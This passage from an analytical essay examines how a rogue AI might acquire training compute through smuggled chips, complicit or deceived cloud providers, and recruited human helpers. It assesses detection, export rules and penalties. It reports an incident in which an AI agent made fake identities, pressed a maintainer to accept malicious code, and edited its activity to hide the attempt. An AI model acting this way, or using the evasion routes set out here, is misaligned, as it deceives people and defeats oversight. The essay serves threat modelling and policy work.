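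Epoch gives the diversion estimate more weight in the final blend because indictments contain specific quantities. The blended median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure, because both estimates have a long tail of very high values, and averaging random draws from two such distributions pushes the median up. Averaging also narrows the published range. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider, because the two estimates use some of the same newspaper reports and their errors are therefore not fully independent.

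### Three estimates that depend on one another

Epoch's figure is higher than two earlier ones. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. It models two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, buy in bulk, and pass on part of the stock.

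ChinaTalk took the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch dates that work to April 2025, which appears to be a mistake for April 2026, because the estimate covers all of 2025 and accounts for the Supermicro case, in which prosecutors brought charges in March 2026.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years, with 90 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 140,000 chips | Not covered | Not covered |
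| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100e, taken from CNAS | 312,000 H100e | 452,000 H100e (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100e | 480,000 H100e | 663,000 H100e (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

(Epoch's two years don't add up to its total because the median of a sum is not the sum of the medians.)

These similar figures support each other less than they appear to, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's work and Epoch borrowed some of CNAS's assumptions about sellers. The figures differ mostly over which chips were smuggled. Epoch assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and one B200 from that generation counts as roughly 2.5 H100s.

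A single case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose 30 percent after the Supermicro news, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

Sastry and colleagues list measurability as one of the advantages of compute. Someone inside a data centre with an inventory can count the chips, but measuring from outside is much less precise. After more than three years of export controls, Epoch's high estimate of smuggled compute was still over five times its low one. The difference is 1.3 million H100 equivalents, enough for more than 400 simultaneous training runs of 10^25 FLOP.

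### What the smuggled chips could train

The table below compares Epoch's estimate with the number of H100s that each size of run needs, again assuming 100 days at 40 percent utilisation.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed | Share of the median stock (660,000) | Share of the low estimate (290,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 0.4 percent | 1 percent |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 4 percent | 10 percent |
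| 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 | 22 percent | 50 percent |
| 1.3 × 10^27 | 376,000 | 57 percent | More than all of it |

A rogue AI would have to gather more than a fifth of all the chips smuggled into China over two years, and use them in one operation, to match the largest training run in Epoch's database. The Supermicro employees allegedly diverted nearly that much, but brokers passed the servers on, and the case led to the largest indictment of its kind.

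Supplying enough smuggled chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP is much easier. CNAS describes a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s for a single customer in China. Those chips could complete such a run in about four months. The order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation. Even so, Epoch includes it in its database, which excludes diversions known to have failed.

Smaller lots of restricted chips were openly for sale, and CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. Among listings that gave the seller's stock, those for whole servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those for separate cards about 400. CNAS warns that these figures are patchy and likely unreliable. If they are even roughly right, one listing could supply the 290 or so chips needed for the lightest further training of an existing model.

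### Why scattered chips are not a cluster

In large-scale training, each chip usually processes its own share of the data, then all the chips combine their results before the next step. This happens many thousands of times, so one slow chip or connection holds up the rest. Old and new chips spread over a dozen cities can't do the work of one cluster with the same total capacity. The chips also have to be brought together with compatible servers, fast network equipment, power and cooling. The original US controls reflected this by covering how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips as well as how fast it could calculate.

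Maintaining smuggled chips is also difficult. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service a cluster of them, though it is unclear how well other engineers could maintain one.

Quartz reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in some three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts. If spread evenly, that would be about 3,200 chips per site. If they were H100s, each site could finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about three months, though a frontier run would take unreasonably long. Spreading chips across many sites therefore hinders the largest runs far more than the smaller ones that a rogue AI might prefer.

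Rented clusters don't have this problem, because their owners have already assembled them. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about a million H100e in foreign data centres, more than twice its figure for smuggled chips. It doubts that they could train large models there, because signals take time to travel long distances. A reader objected that distance from the customer is no real barrier to training. That seems right, because the chips exchange most of their data with one another inside the data centre, and a delay of a fraction of a second in sending progress reports to the customer doesn't matter.

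### How far the analogy holds

Officials who enforce export controls try to keep chips from certain buyers, but they don't monitor what the chips compute. The smuggling figures are therefore evidence about how easily hardware leaves its supplier's control. They can't show how long a training run on that hardware would go unnoticed, because Chinese AI companies had no need to hide their training runs and could publish the results.

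They could do so because their own government permits the trade. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, so dealers can advertise and buyers can install the chips in ordinary data centres with grid connections and hired staff. A rogue AI has no such home market by default. If every government treated supplying a rogue AI as a serious crime, the AI would have to keep its chips hidden for as long as it used them, which smugglers to China never had to do. Demand would also be smaller, because a rogue AI is one customer and the smugglers served a whole national industry.

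Smuggling to China makes the problem look worse than it would be in those respects, but easier in others. Reporters could estimate the size of the market because sellers wanted customers to find them, and investigators could trace repeat offenders back to earlier shipments. An AI that bought once, through one intermediary, would leave much less evidence.

An AI could also use the existing smuggling market rather than build its own network. It would only need to find a person or front company to order from a dealer who doesn't ask what the chips are for. The dealer might refuse to sell to a rogue AI, and the Chinese government might treat one very differently from a domestic AI company, but both would first have to discover that an AI was behind the order.

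Cost is probably a better reason to doubt that a rogue AI would buy chips from smugglers. The order for 2,400 H100s came to $50,000 a chip, servers included, which would rent an H100 for nearly three years at $2 an hour. Buying the chips for a 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP at the smuggler's price would cost about $145 million, roughly ten times as much as renting them. An AI that can pass as an ordinary business would do better to rent, unless cloud companies check their customers well or it needs the chips for several years of trials.

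The November 2026 rule makes renting harder for Chinese companies. In one respect it also comes closer to monitoring than earlier controls did, because chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their owner starts to use them for restricted customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). But the licence requirement depends on who the customer is (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). A rogue AI that rented through a company with no ties to a restricted country would need no licence, however large its training run. The rule could still help an investigator, since BIS expects chip suppliers to keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers.

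The amount of smuggling also reflects how little the United States spent on preventing it. CNAS compares about $55 million a year for export enforcement at BIS with the roughly $140 million that smugglers probably made from just three reported cases. A government that feared a rogue AI might spend far more, so these figures don't show how much a well-funded control would leak.

### Tracking chips after the sale

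In June 2025, CNAS proposed that Congress raise BIS's budget from $191 million to the $313 million the White House had requested for 2026. It also suggested requiring companies to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or transferred to a new owner. The notifications would be especially useful against a rogue AI, because BIS would have a record of who owns a chip even when the chip stays in a permitted country.

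CNAS also proposed giving people who report smuggling a share of the resulting fines. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to set up such a programme, as NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026) reported. The bill still needed the House's approval.

Location verification is the most discussed technical remedy. In the usual design, a trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than a millisecond, the reply must come from less than 100 kilometres away. Delays can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but it can't seem closer because the signal can't travel any faster. If the reply really comes from the chip in question, its owner can prove that it is near a server in, say, Malaysia, and so not in China.

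The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that location verification can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building. The check also doesn't show what the chip is doing or for whom. If a rogue AI rented chips from a data centre in Malaysia, they would all pass. Location verification would affect the AI mainly by shrinking the supply of smuggled chips and giving investigators a list of chips that had stopped replying.

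On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its location-tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software is free. Nvidia gave no start date. The requirement depends on customers' cooperation, and owners of chips that have already been smuggled have no reason to install the software.

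The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for advanced chips that leave the United States. A House committee approved it in March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that in early December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act is likely to become law, though it has not yet done so.

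The Act would not necessarily require timed replies. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several acceptable methods, including periodic on-site audits and periodic certificates from American companies that control the chips. The March 2026 version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so an owner might have time to move things before the inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. It would apply more strongly to a training run, because an operator can pause one for a day.

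The chip industry has opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also reports that Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, but the method has not been tested against people determined to defeat it.

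The commercial objection is stronger. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts to avoid those rules. He expects the new chip bills to add cost and uncertainty and to push customers towards Chinese suppliers. Supporters at the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, argue that location verification would instead let BIS approve more exports, because it could check where the chips went.

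If the former congressman is right that a tracking rule would drive buyers away, the rule would end up covering a smaller share of AI chips. He writes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. These chips are less powerful than Nvidia's best, but they can train models. The Chip Security Act would not require tracking on them, and only the Chinese government could.

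## Companies that look away or take part

An AI cannot sign a contract to buy or rent chips, so a rogue AI would need at least one company to act for it, and others to sell, house or rent out the hardware. Some of these companies might be deceived, while others might ignore reasons for suspicion or knowingly break the rules. Customer checks protect an honest company from being deceived, but they are useless if the company running them is complicit.

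| Company | What a rogue AI could get from it | What could catch the deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deceived: it checks the customer but believes a false account | Chips or rented capacity, sold to what looks like an ordinary business | Independent proof of who owns the customer and pays its bills, and a visit after delivery |
| Negligent: it has reasons for suspicion and doesn't follow them up | Rented capacity or data-centre space, with few questions asked | A legal duty to ask, and audits by outsiders |
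| Complicit: it knows it is breaking the rules | A legal buyer and a site | Evidence the company doesn't control, such as its suppliers' sales records, electricity use, government inspections or reports from employees |

A company can also be complicit in wrongdoing without knowing whom it is helping. A firm that knowingly breaks an export rule for a Chinese customer may have no idea that an AI is behind the order. Its managers might refuse if they knew, since arming a rogue AI is very different from smuggling for money. But they have already decided not to ask many questions, and a rogue AI would need only this ordinary kind of complicity.

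### Supermicro

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the Californian server maker Supermicro, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker, Ting-Wei Sun. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the indictment alleges that the three steered orders for customers in China through a company in Southeast Asia that claimed to be the final user of the servers.

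That company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Jacobs, in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, treats the whole sum as smuggled, but the department is more specific about only part of it, saying that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

Even the smaller sum, $510 million, buys a lot of compute. In an order for 2,400 H100s that CNAS described, each chip and its share of the server cost $50,000. At that price, $510 million buys about 10,000 chips. If they were H100s, they could perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, so a few weeks of shipments would be enough for three simultaneous training runs of 10^25 FLOP.

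Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the Taiwan manager was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Sun's plea does not prove the case against the other two, and the dollar figures remain the prosecutors' claims.

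Supermicro is not a defendant, as the company noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). In August it said an independent investigation had found that its current senior management knew nothing of the alleged scheme (The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products*). The same month, Taiwan indicted nine people over allegedly forged export documents. They reportedly include two Supermicro employees and a senior manager at Nvidia (Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026).

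If the allegations are true, the buyer's executives were complicit and Supermicro's compliance team was deceived, partly by one of the company's founders. Whether the company was also negligent is in dispute. *Super Micro Board Sued Over Alleged China Diversions* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that a shareholder has sued its directors and officers for allegedly enabling the scheme. Supermicro had a financial incentive to look away, because the alleged front company supplied one in every 20 dollars that Supermicro earned in 2024 and 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026).

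The end-user check, which should establish who will use a product and where, failed. Before the sales, Supermicro's staff relied on information from the buyer and from colleagues who allegedly wanted the orders to go through. The company's audit of the buyer that prosecutors describe took place in August 2025, about three months after the $510 million of shipments. A 100-day training run that began in mid-May would have finished around 23 August. To be of much use against a rogue AI, an audit would have had to come sooner, from people the sales side could not mislead.

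The later government inspection, in December 2025, may have worked better. Prosecutors say Sun made false statements to a Commerce Department officer during it, and they charged him three months later.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a neocloud based in Singapore, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 GPUs, the chips Nvidia sells for AI, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000.

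If the difference of about 50,000 GPUs consisted entirely of H100s, it would be enough for 17 simultaneous training runs of 10^25 FLOP. The difference doesn't prove smuggling, because chips can be in storage, in transit or at a site the supplier hasn't visited, and the two counts may not cover the same dates. In December 2025 Nvidia said its own review had found no evidence of diversion, and Megaspeed said it complied with all export rules (UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*). But Nvidia had sold Megaspeed billions of dollars' worth of chips, so an independent count would be stronger evidence.

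US authorities had disclosed no charges against Megaspeed by mid-November 2026, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and inspected Megaspeed in June, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list that month. At least five months passed between the start of the inquiry and the end of direct sales, which is longer than a 100-day run.

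*Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, says that police and customs officers began a separate investigation of Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025, over possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. They learned that the US was also investigating Megaspeed only when US officials arrived for the June inspection, about four months later.

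Singapore's police say that Supermicro gave them limited help when they later sought information from it. In July 2025 they asked the US authorities to intervene, and they have repeated the request several times since September, with little result. Supermicro says it has engaged with every request from Singapore and that Megaspeed was never its customer.

In February 2026 the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over the declarations. They warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information about her role, and Singapore barred her from returning. The investigation of the company and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

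It is too early to say that Megaspeed broke any law. The clearest weakness this case shows is in tracking chips after delivery. No single authority could follow them from the American supplier through Singapore to Malaysia and beyond. Singapore enforces its own laws against fraud and false declarations, but not other countries' unilateral export controls. A rogue AI's front company might therefore be able to move servers through Singapore while honestly declaring where they were going.

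Megaspeed could also serve Chinese companies without moving any chips to China. According to UA.News, the *Financial Times* reported that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was Megaspeed's largest customer and had lent it money in 2024. Renting chips to Alibaba from a data centre in Malaysia was legal under a common reading of the rules at the time.

### What a cloud company has to know

Banks must establish who their customers are, and several American proposals would have put a similar duty on cloud companies. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained very large models. The department had not issued a final rule a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The proposal covered only foreign customers, so it would not have applied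 to a rogue AI using an American front company.

US export rules were unclear about renting chips. In October 2023 BIS barred companies from sending advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether renting the chips to such an entity counted. Data centres in Southeast Asia grew quickly on the assumption that it didn't. When BIS issued its remote-access rule in November 2026, it said the 2023 wording had always covered rentals, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A company that served Chinese customers during those three years might have been following the usual legal advice or ignoring an obvious risk, and regulators will struggle to punish negligence if the rule was this unclear.

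The new rule is clearer about who has to ask. It puts much of the burden on the companies that supply chips to data centres:

1. Before supplying chips, the seller is expected to find out how the data centre checks its customers and whether any of them belong to companies from restricted countries.
2. The seller keeps records of the answers.
3. If the data centre won't give enough information, the seller has to resolve the problem before going ahead. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that a seller who gets no answer "is presumed" to know of a forbidden use.
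4. The seller tells the buyer that a later change to a restricted use needs permission.

Step 3 is the most useful against a company that looks away, because a company can no longer protect itself by staying silent. The rule also counts the combined capacity of linked data centres, and it covers access through an intermediary and customers that train models on behalf of a restricted company. Data centres that already serve restricted customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

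According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to protect existing export restrictions, so a front company with no ties to a restricted country still needs no licence. But the rule's ownership questions might expose a customer whose ownership makes no sense.

The rule could cover rogue AI with few additions. The law could require a licence, or at least a report, for any customer that buys more than a certain amount of compute and whose real owner the provider cannot identify. It could also require the provider to ask what the compute is for, which the present rule mostly does not address. But lawful start-ups would have to reveal more about their owners and plans, often to a cloud company that competes with them.

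Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A government with both numbers could notice when a company had imported far more chips than it could be running on the electricity it used.

### Would providers look hard enough?

In June 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published a game-theoretic study of how cloud providers could spot large training runs. Game theory suits the problem because customers can adapt to whatever the provider looks for. If a provider checks only accounts above some size, a customer who wants to hide a large run will stay below it. Random checks on smaller accounts make this riskier for the customer, even if the provider can run only a few.

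A simple example, with invented numbers rather than RAND's, shows why a provider might not check enough. Checking a customer pays for itself if:

chance that the customer is a front for a rogue AI × provider's loss from serving it > cost of the check

Suppose one large customer in 10,000 is such a front and a thorough check costs $20,000. The check pays for itself only if serving a rogue AI would cost the provider more than $200 million. The harm to others could be far greater, but the provider would pay for only part of it, and perhaps none if nobody traced the training run back to its data centre.

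The same numbers are a good argument for compulsory checks. Renting 2,900 H100s for 100 days costs about $14 million, so a $20,000 check would add about 0.14 percent to the bill. A provider that checks voluntarily risks losing customers to one that doesn't, and requiring every provider to check would remove that risk.

The AI faces a choice too. Renting is worth the risk to it if the chance of being caught is lower than:

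gain from an unnoticed run ÷ (gain from an unnoticed run + loss from being caught)

If an AI would lose nine times as much by being caught as it stands to gain, a 10 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. An AI that expects newer systems to make it irrelevant within months has little to lose, so even an 80 percent chance might not stop it. Checks therefore deter patient AIs most easily, and those may not be the most urgent to stop.

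Each run an AI needs gives the provider another chance to catch it. If an AI needs ten runs, each with an independent 10 percent chance of detection, it has about a 65 percent chance of being caught at least once. But the chances may not be independent. A front company that passes a provider's check once will probably pass the same check again, so using different kinds of checks helps more than repeating one.

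Providers would also have to share what they find, because a customer that splits its work among them would escape the chip-hour totals that Egan and Heim propose. A regulator could combine the providers' records without seeing any code or data, if it could reliably tell which accounts had the same owner.

### Penalties and profits

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is larger than the profit. Epoch's median assumption is that about a quarter of chip smuggling comes to light. Even if every discovery led to a fine, the fine would then have to be more than about four times the profit. If Supermicro made a 10 percent profit on the $2.5 billion of disputed sales, it would have made $250 million, and it would take a fine of about $1 billion to cancel that out.

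| Case | Money involved | Consequences so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion of sales to the alleged front company | One guilty plea; company not charged |
| Megaspeed | At least 136,000 GPUs imported | No US charges disclosed; Nvidia has stopped selling to it |
| Hao Global | $50 million of Nvidia technology and cash seized | Company and owner pleaded guilty |

Hao Global, a company in Houston, is the clearest example of proven complicity. It and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025). The $50 million the authorities seized is large compared with the roughly $140 million that CNAS thinks smugglers made from three earlier cases. But the seizure overstates the punishment, because the seized chips are partly just goods that the smugglers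 failed to deliver.

Individuals have more to fear, since conspiring to violate export controls carries up to 20 years in prison. Under the Trump administration, prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations by November 2026 (Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*). Singapore charged four people and four companies between February 2025 and July 2026 for offences including fraud over server purchases, which also carry up to 20 years. But maximum sentences are a poor guide to what a judge will impose, and prison is no threat to someone who stays out of prosecutors' reach.

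Supermicro's shares lost a third of their value the day after the charges, according to Jacobs, although the disputed customer had supplied only about 5 percent of its revenue. No court could have penalized the company so quickly. The risk of such a loss should get the attention of any board of directors, but it does less to restrain an employee who hopes to earn a commission this year. Most of the loss also fell on shareholders who had no part in the sales.

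Supermicro had already pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer hardware to Iran and paid fines, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal*. Two cases twenty years apart make it hard to believe that one conviction fixes a company's controls for good, though they don't show that fines fail in general.

Fines work worst on shell companies set up only to make a purchase, because they have no reputation and few assets, and their owners can abandon them once the chips have arrived. A fine that comes after a catastrophe also does little good. It would make more sense to punish providers for failing to check a large customer, whether or not the customer turned out to be dangerous. An inspector could find such a failure in a routine audit, before any harm was done.

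### Why large suppliers might refuse

The best argument against this pessimism is that a handful of companies control most of the hardware and have far more to lose than a rogue AI could offer them. The market is certainly concentrated, though Jacobs's estimate that Nvidia has more than 95 percent of the world's AI processing capacity seems too high, given how many chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. For a large cloud company, $14 million for a 100-day run is a trivial sale, and its managers would be foolish to risk criminal charges and the company's reputation for it.

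A dominant supplier can also act without a court order. Nvidia cut off its largest customer in Southeast Asia within about a month of the Commerce Department's request for records. A neocloud that can't buy new chips will soon have only old ones to rent out, so losing Nvidia as a supplier could hurt it more than most fines.

Nvidia used this power late. The US inquiry had begun the year before, and the "no sell" list did not affect the chips that Megaspeed already had. A government may need to press a supplier to act against a customer it profits from.

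The argument is strongest for frontier training runs. Anyone who wants 29,000 H100s in one place has to deal with a large provider or become a very large buyer, and either should attract attention. The argument is much weaker for a run on 2,900 chips, and weaker still for further training on 290, because many smaller companies could supply those. For a neocloud with 3,000 chips, a customer who wants nearly all of them for 100 days and pays in advance would provide most of the year's profit.

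## People an AI pays, deceives or persuades

A front company that rents those 3,000 chips for a rogue AI needs a human to represent it, and a careful provider will ask for that person's passport or a video call. Unless a government lends it officials, the AI has to find such people itself. It can persuade them that its cause deserves help, deceive them about whom they are working for, or pay them enough that they don't ask who their employer is.

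### The jobs that still need a person

How many people the AI needs depends mainly on whether it rents chips or buys them. If it rents, it needs someone to be the director of a front company, hold the bank account and answer the provider's questions. One person could do all of that, because the provider's staff run the hardware.

Buying takes more people. A stock of 2,900 H100s arrives as about 360 servers with eight chips each. Someone has to take delivery and find a building with a 4-megawatt power supply. Electricians and network engineers have to install everything, and technicians have to replace the parts that fail during the run. A few dozen people could probably manage this, while a site for 29,000 chips would be a construction project and might involve several hundred. (These headcounts are rough guesses.)

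Most of these people wouldn't need to know about the AI. An electrician who wires a data centre for a start-up doesn't usually ask what the start-up plans to train. The start-up's director and whoever handles its money are more likely to notice that nobody has met the person in charge.

### Persuasion

Current AI systems are better than expert humans at changing people's minds in a short text conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A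 control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and were paid to research them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
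| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims shifted people further, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were poor at spotting the false ones.

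In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by about 7 pence.

Recruiting the director of a front company would be much harder than getting these donations. The participants gave money they had just received to a respectable charity, and then they were finished. A director would have to keep going for months, could go to prison, and would have time to reconsider or ask a friend. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that their human persuaders were strangers to the participants, so the AI's advantage may not hold against people the audience already trusts, such as a recruit's sister.

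The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. After four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. A rogue AI could talk to its recruits every day, but nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

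An average effect is also the wrong measure for recruitment, because the AI needs only a few people. If it approaches 100,000 people and one in 10,000 agrees to help, it has ten helpers, which is enough for a rented cluster. But the other 99,990 will have heard the proposal and turned it down, and if one in a thousand of them tells the police, there will be about 100 reports. The AI could avoid most of these reports by not revealing its real purpose until late in the conversation, or at all, but it would then be relying on deception.

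### Deception

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to trick a stranger into helping it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network and let them use the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to.

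The agent researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. It then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposed change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. It also sent messages and files directly to people to try to get them to run harmful code.

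AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the rules, spread over 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The activity continued from 25 to 28 July, until AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run within an hour of that alert.

The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the exercise to solve the task. AISI can't be sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. But nobody told it to deceive anyone, and it sometimes broke the rules even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

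The maintainer's refusal is only mildly reassuring. Maintainers expect bad code from strangers, and this one could read the code before deciding. Landlords and freight companies can check a customer's papers but not the customer's purpose, and they make money by accepting the customer. The agent was also improvising over a few days to complete a test, whereas a rogue AI could spend months building a false identity and have a real person appear under that name.

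### Payment

The best evidence about paid helpers comes from North Korea, which has sent thousands of IT workers abroad to get remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen names. The government takes an estimated 85 to 90 percent of what they earn. Much like a rogue AI, these workers can do the job online but can't receive a company laptop at an American address, open an American bank account in their own name or pass for an American in an identity check. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped the FBI against these workers, calls these problems "physical, financial, and legal" in Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026).

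They solve these problems by hiring Americans to help. The employer mails a laptop to the helper's home, and the helper plugs it in and installs software that lets the worker use it from abroad. A home with many of these laptops is called a laptop farm.

Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm in Arizona. In 2020 a stranger contacted her on LinkedIn and asked her to "be the U.S. face" of a company, Michigan Public (2025) reported. She then helped workers get jobs at 309 American companies, in a scheme that made more than $17 million, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). Investigators who searched her home in October 2023 found more than 90 laptops. She pleaded guilty. Her lawyers said she hadn't initially understood that the work was illegal, so the workers may have deceived her at first and later just paid her.

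This seems to be a common path. The FBI says recruiters look for people who are short of money. The job seems easy at first, and then "more gets asked of them," a CrowdStrike executive says in Volz's *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*. Helpers now go to job interviews, appear on camera in meetings, and even give fingerprints and urine samples for the people they represent. If an AI used such a helper as a company's director, a cloud provider that asked to see the director on video would see a real person with a real passport.

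The pay is low. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, Matthew Knoot of Nashville received $15,100 for about 13 months of hosting laptops, less than $1,200 a month, and Erick Prince of New York received $89,000 over four years. Paying ten helpers as much as Prince received would add only about 6 percent to the $14 million cost of a 100-day run on 2,900 rented chips.

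| Helpers | How long the scheme ran | What it earned | Prison sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christina Chapman | About 3 years | More than $17 million | 102 months |
| Matthew Knoot | About 13 months | More than $250,000 | 18 months |
| Erick Prince | About 4 years | More than $943,000 | 18 months |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | Nearly 4 years | More than $5 million | 108 and 92 months |

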